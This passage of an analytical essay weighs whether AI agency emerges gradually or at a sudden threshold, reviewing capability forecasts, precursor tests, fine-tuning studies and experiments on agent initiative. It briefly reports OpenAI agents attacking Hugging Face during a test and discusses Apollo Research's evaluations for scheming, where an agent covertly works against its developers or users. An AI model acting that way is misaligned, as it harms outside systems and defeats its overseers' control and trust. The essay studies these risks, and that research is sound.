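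So the rule slows research most when a new model is a leap, which is when people who expect a threshold would most want a delay. But even then it adds less than two months per model, and it may not apply when it is needed, because the wait begins after training and covers only research that improves future models. Such a rule would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test. Amodei's other proposals would cover some of this gap by requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model, and by letting the government block training it considers too dangerous.

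The rule would also need to define "significantly greater capabilities". Ten successive 10% improvements would make a model about 2.6 times as good, perhaps without any of them triggering a wait. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. Even if no progress happened during the 14-day waits, they would add only 84 days over six generations of models. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what others do. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

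Lifland would also rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research than block models that reach capability thresholds without better safeguards. Inspectors could probably check such a cap more easily than measure a model's abilities, and it would still apply if those abilities jumped between tests. But someone would have to choose the size of the cap, and companies could still make rapid progress under it if they found much more efficient methods.

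## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

The necessary safety margin depends on which view is right. The most useful evidence comes from tests for which the two views imply different results, with the predictions made in advance.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

If competence grows gradually, people should be able to extend the trend and predict how well next year's agents will do. If agents cross a threshold during the forecast period, those predictions should fail badly on many kinds of task at once.

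Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made forecasts of this kind in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025). They drew a straight line through the leading models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that links a model's rating to its benchmark score. When they tested the method on 38 existing models, using earlier models to predict later ones, the typical error for leading models was about ten percentage points.

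Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026, agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in the researchers' simple scaffold and 87% in the best public scaffolds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. The last column below is a rough conversion into time, based on when Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach higher scores.

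| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 87% | 80.9% | about 3 months late |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 82% | about 6 months early |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.13 | more than a year early |

The 80.9% is the best reported score, so it tests the 87% forecast, not the 54% one. The RE-Bench comparison is the least fair of the three, because the forecast relied on lightly tuned agents and the outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the forecasts left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

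If agents' general ability had leapt in 2025, they should have beaten all three forecasts, but they fell short of one. This is only mild evidence against a leap, because a leap may not show on a benchmark where scores have little room left to rise. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved just 87% of the SWE-bench problems, so even a far better model might have gained only a few points.

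### A faster trend or a broken one?

A forecast can fail because progress was faster than the forecaster assumed or because the trend broke, and only a break supports a threshold. As with the index of Anthropic's progress, a faster trend and a one-time jump can put agents equally far ahead of a forecast after a year. Sufficiently precise measurements, taken regularly, would distinguish the two.

So far, the evidence hasn't distinguished the two views. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 to 40 hours as the most likely range. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That was half of the year-end figure with ten months left, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so the true advance may have been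 tiny, even though a rise from five hours to 12 in two and a half months looks like a sudden jump.

Cotra also describes how AI could suddenly become able to complete much longer projects without gaining any new ability. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but they can usually split up a month of software work. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by handing pieces to one another. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. If it did work, the chart would rise suddenly because of how the agents organised their work.

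In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, scored ten further forecasts. For each of five fields, Cotra had named an easier milestone with an 80% chance of being reached in 2026 and a harder one with a 20% chance. The post reports that AI had by then solved the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was unclear whether an agent could organise a children's birthday party, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was far out of reach. Milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. Someone who thinks general intelligence is all or nothing would have to say that it hadn't arrived by August, since it should have helped with the party too.

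*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies expected too little progress. Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low as well. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had misjudged the speed of progress, and his forecasts improved after he corrected for this.

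The largest forecasting miss is harder to classify. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics with known answers, rose in bursts over the same period.

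| Date | Best FrontierMath score | Change in the odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before o3 | 2% | |
| After OpenAI announced o3 | 24% | 15 times |
| End of 2025 | 41% | 2 times |
| September 2026 | 94% | 23 times |

The step at o3 could plausibly count as a break, and it coincided with a new training method. It also made progress in mathematics visible well over a year in advance. Todd saw those scores and still put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly from expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. Experts can see a benchmark improve and still misjudge what the improvement will lead to. The same could happen with agency, where the benchmarks measure what people worry about less directly.

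### How much should one good forecast count?

Bayes' rule shows how far a successful forecast should move someone's opinion. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a person starts with even odds between the two views, and thinks a forecast will land within its error range with probability 0.7 if agency grows gradually and 0.2 if it has a threshold. After one success, the probability of gradual growth is

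0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.78

so it rises from 50% to about 78%. After a failure, it would fall to 27%.

The figure of 0.2 assumes that the threshold lies inside the forecast period. If it lies later, people who believe in a threshold expect the same smooth progress during the period as those who believe in gradual growth, and give the forecast the same 0.7 chance of success. If there is only a 10% chance that the threshold falls within the period, the probability of success on the threshold view is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65. This is so close to 0.7 that a successful forecast would barely favor the gradual view.

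| Chance that the threshold, if there is one, falls in the forecast period | Chance of success under the threshold view | Probability of gradual growth after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 45% | 61% |
| 10% | 65% | 52% |
| 0% | 70% | 50% |

Smooth progress so far is weak evidence against a threshold still ahead. If water warms by one degree a minute from 20 to 90 degrees, its temperature plots as a straight line, but it will still boil if the heating continues.

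Years of smooth progress are evidence against a threshold if its proponents say when they expect it. Suppose the two views start out equally likely, and that a threshold, if there is one, would be obvious and equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years. Five years without one would raise the probability of gradual growth from 50% to 67%, and ten years would raise it to 100%. If proponents don't name a period, smooth progress doesn't count against their view, but the view also doesn't help a safety team plan.

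The benchmarks in these forecasts tend to rise together, so three successful predictions from one method are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Simple tests of the underlying skills

Forecasts based on dates don't show what drives progress. Researchers could instead measure the skills that long tasks seem to need and check whether they predict success on those tasks. If agency grows by degrees, these skills should improve first and predict that success. If agency depends on something beyond these skills, a model that gains it should do much better as an agent than expected from its other scores.

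*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested this with small, automatically generated puzzles for persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and found a correlation of 0.95 between adaptability and SWE-bench results. The adaptability puzzle comes from developmental psychology. One puzzle takes an agent about ten steps, yet its scores closely track results on tests that take hundreds. The researchers also used the puzzle scores to predict SWE-bench results. Their predictions were correct but had wide error bars, and they want to test more models. A small sample can make a correlation look more exact than it is. If there were eight models, for instance, a measured 0.95 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.99.

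Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, went further by predicting agents' scores from tests that involve no agent. From nearly 60,000 questions on subjects such as reasoning, coding and following instructions, their method picks at most a few hundred whose answers best predict success on a given agent benchmark. They tried it on 14 models and four agent benchmarks, predicting each model's score from the others. The average error was under four percentage points, and the method identified the better of two models about 85% of the time.

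For these 14 models, success as an agent seems to consist mostly of general skills that ordinary questions can measure, even though an agent also has to use tools and recover from errors over many steps. But developers train most leading models on both ordinary questions and agent tasks, which alone could make the scores rise together. All 14 models may also lie on the same side of a threshold. The method becomes a better test when researchers apply it to each new model on release. If a model scored 20 points above its predicted score on several agent benchmarks, that would be a strong sign that something had changed.

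Precursor tests for dangerous behaviour have a poorer record. In 2024 Apollo Research built tests of whether models could reason about themselves and about what other people know, as an early warning for scheming, in which an agent covertly works against its developers or users. It later compared the results with direct tests of scheming on 22 models. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports that the easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard versions were uninformative or misleading. Many hard versions depended on a single unexpected insight, so even very capable models scored zero. Scores on the precursor tests also tracked general ability much more closely than scores on the scheming tests did. Apollo Research suggests this is because the scheming tests partly measure how inclined a model is to scheme.

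If testers look for an early, partial form of a behaviour and find nothing, but the behaviour later appears, either there was no partial form to find or they looked for the wrong thing. Only the first explanation would support the threshold view.

### Drawing an ability out early

Instead of waiting for a larger model, researchers can fine-tune a smaller one, meaning train it further on examples of a single task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more examples move the point of appearance further down. They described a model's score with two straight lines that meet at an elbow:

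score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, which falls as models improve, and B is roughly the score from guessing. The score stays flat until L drops below E, then climbs at a rate set by A. For a model fine-tuned on D examples, the elbow lies at

E = k × log(D)^α + C

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the data. The researchers fine-tuned versions of a small model on different amounts of data, fitted this curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a prediction of how good a model has to be before prompting alone is enough.

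They used copies of a model with 3 billion weights to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would acquire four abilities. If training computation grows tenfold every two years, their range converts into time as follows.

| Task | How much more computation the prediction could cover | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge exam | 4.3 times | 15 months |
| School mathematics | 3.9 times | 14 months |
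| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 9 months |
| Common sense questions | 1.9 times | 7 months |

They also applied the method to a hard programming test. Every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero on it, including the largest, which has 70 billion weights. The method predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion weights, but no LLaMA 2 model was that large, so they could not check the prediction.

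The elbow is defined as a sharp threshold, yet Snell and colleagues could predict where it would be, so an ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. In practice, a developer with a year's warning of a jump is in much the same position as one who faces gradual growth.

To test agency this way, one would fine-tune a series of weaker models on long tasks. It would favour gradual growth if each model did somewhat better than the last, and a threshold if they all failed until just before models without the fine-tuning began to succeed. But the researchers doubt that the method carries over easily to agents, because agents have to combine many skills and limited training on many tasks at once often does little for general ability. They also don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up the formation of a new one, which is close to the question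 that divides the two views.

### Many checkpoints and repeated runs

To tell whether an ability arrived over a day of training or over months, researchers need to compare many checkpoints saved during training, not just finished models. If a change takes up 2% of training, there is about a 60% chance that none of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints will fall within it, whereas about four out of 200 will. Researchers also need to repeat the training runs, because chance can determine which networks learn a general method.

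*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) combined these ideas in small networks learning to copy repeated text. As in the "Inspector Varga" example, the ability depends on a pair of attention heads. The head that attends to the previous word develops first. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random starting points, and recorded when this head reached a fixed strength in each. The timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the networks would acquire the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 training steps in advance, or about 15% of the run.

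Other signals did worse. General prediction error ranked the networks just as well but gave only about 50 steps of warning. Small early improvements in copying, which a tester watching behaviour would rely on, did not predict when the jump would come.

Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new networks. For each network, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would appear. The ability appeared within that window in all ten networks of a wider design and in nine of ten that learned a different artificial language. The rule also gave no false alarms in networks that Howe had prevented from acquiring the ability.

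Two further experiments show how such a test can mislead. Howe designed a language in which noting the previous word is useful for another reason. The first head then formed in all ten networks that could never learn to copy, so the alarm was wrong every time. Requiring an early sign of copying as well removed all the false alarms. Changing the training settings also broke the fixed delay of 975 steps. What stayed roughly constant was a ratio, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way to the jump:

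time of the jump ≈ 1.19 × time of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 would put the jump near step 5,950.

This change had the new mechanism and sudden gain that people who expect a threshold have in mind, and a continuous internal measurement showed early signs of it. But Howe knew which mechanism to look for, and no one has a similar description of agency. Large developers also can't repeat their biggest runs 30 times, and public checkpoints are often too far apart. The open model OLMo-2, for example, had the first head but not the copying ability after 1 billion tokens, and had both by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion.

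Whether many skills improve together is better evidence about agency than the shape of any one skill's learning curve, because networks learn some skills abruptly even when their average progress is smooth. If scores for planning, noticing mistakes and asking for help all rose within the same few training checkpoints in several runs, the natural explanation would be a shared mechanism.

### What agents do without a goal

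None of these tests can show whether models are more inclined to pursue goals of their own. Researchers can test that only if they stop assigning goals. If agency appears at a threshold, models should show little initiative until one generation starts and sustains its own projects in many settings. If agency grows by degrees, initiative should be weak and patchy at first and strengthen from one generation to the next.

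In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six leading models a memory, a way to message a human operator, and no task, then ran each model three times for ten rounds. Every model found something to do. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all their runs. In one run, o3 invented a variation on an ant-inspired algorithm, wrote the code, and found four bugs without being able to run it. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs philosophising about its own nature.

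This apparent initiative could be obedience, because the prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. A model following those instructions would behave the same way as one inclined to start a project on its own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent with a similar limitation, since its software makes it set its own tasks. Both setups can show that a model can come up with goals and follow them, but not that it is inclined to. A better test would allow the agent to do nothing and measure how often it does so. Szeider's six models also came out within four months of one another, so they can't show a trend.

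*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder form of initiative, help that the user didn't ask for. In one conversation, a user finishes planning an event and mentions loading the car the next day. One model wishes the user a safe drive, while another suggests packing in reverse order so that the things needed first come out first. The researchers scored 16 models at 624 such moments in 198 conversations.

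| When the model can help | Average correlation with six standard benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Early on, from one detail | 0.80 |
| Midway, by combining details | 0.86 |
| After the user says the task is finished | 0.51 |

After the task was finished, the best model, GPT-5.5, offered useful help only 37% of the time. Kimi K2.6, which rivals it on standard tests of programming and mathematics, did so 7% of the time. Harfi and colleagues think the models differ partly in policy as well as in ability. Developers may have trained some of them to stop when the user is done. If so, one decision about training could abruptly change this kind of initiative while every measure of competence continued along its existing trend.

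Unrequested actions are also easy to misread. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that an agent may take a step that seems to serve its own interests because of an unclear instruction or an association it learned in training. Researchers could adapt a method psychologists use on rats and make the outcome of a self-chosen project worthless halfway through. An agent pursuing that outcome should then drop the project, while one following a habit would probably carry on.

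### Which observations would count against each side?

The gradual view would be hard to defend if a new model did far better as an agent than its other scores predicted, on unrelated kinds of work at once, and was more than a year ahead of the trend on a continuous measure. Testers would also need to have fine-tuned the previous model and run it in several good scaffolds without finding a partial version of the new ability. Otherwise, the apparent leap might only reflect a failure to bring out what the older model could do.

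The best evidence against the threshold view would be agents progressing from day-long to year-long projects in many fields, including those where success is hard to score. Forecasters would have to predict each stage, and the agents' initiative would have to show no sudden change along the way. At some point, a threshold would no longer be needed to explain how agency developed. People who expect a threshold could say in advance where that point is, for example when an agent can run a company for a year without help.

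Defenders of the gradual view should make a similar commitment by stating the fastest rise they would still call gradual, since a steep enough logistic curve is effectively a threshold. They should concede if success on month-long projects went from 10% to 90% with only a threefold increase in computation, and neither compounding errors nor a new training method explained the rise.
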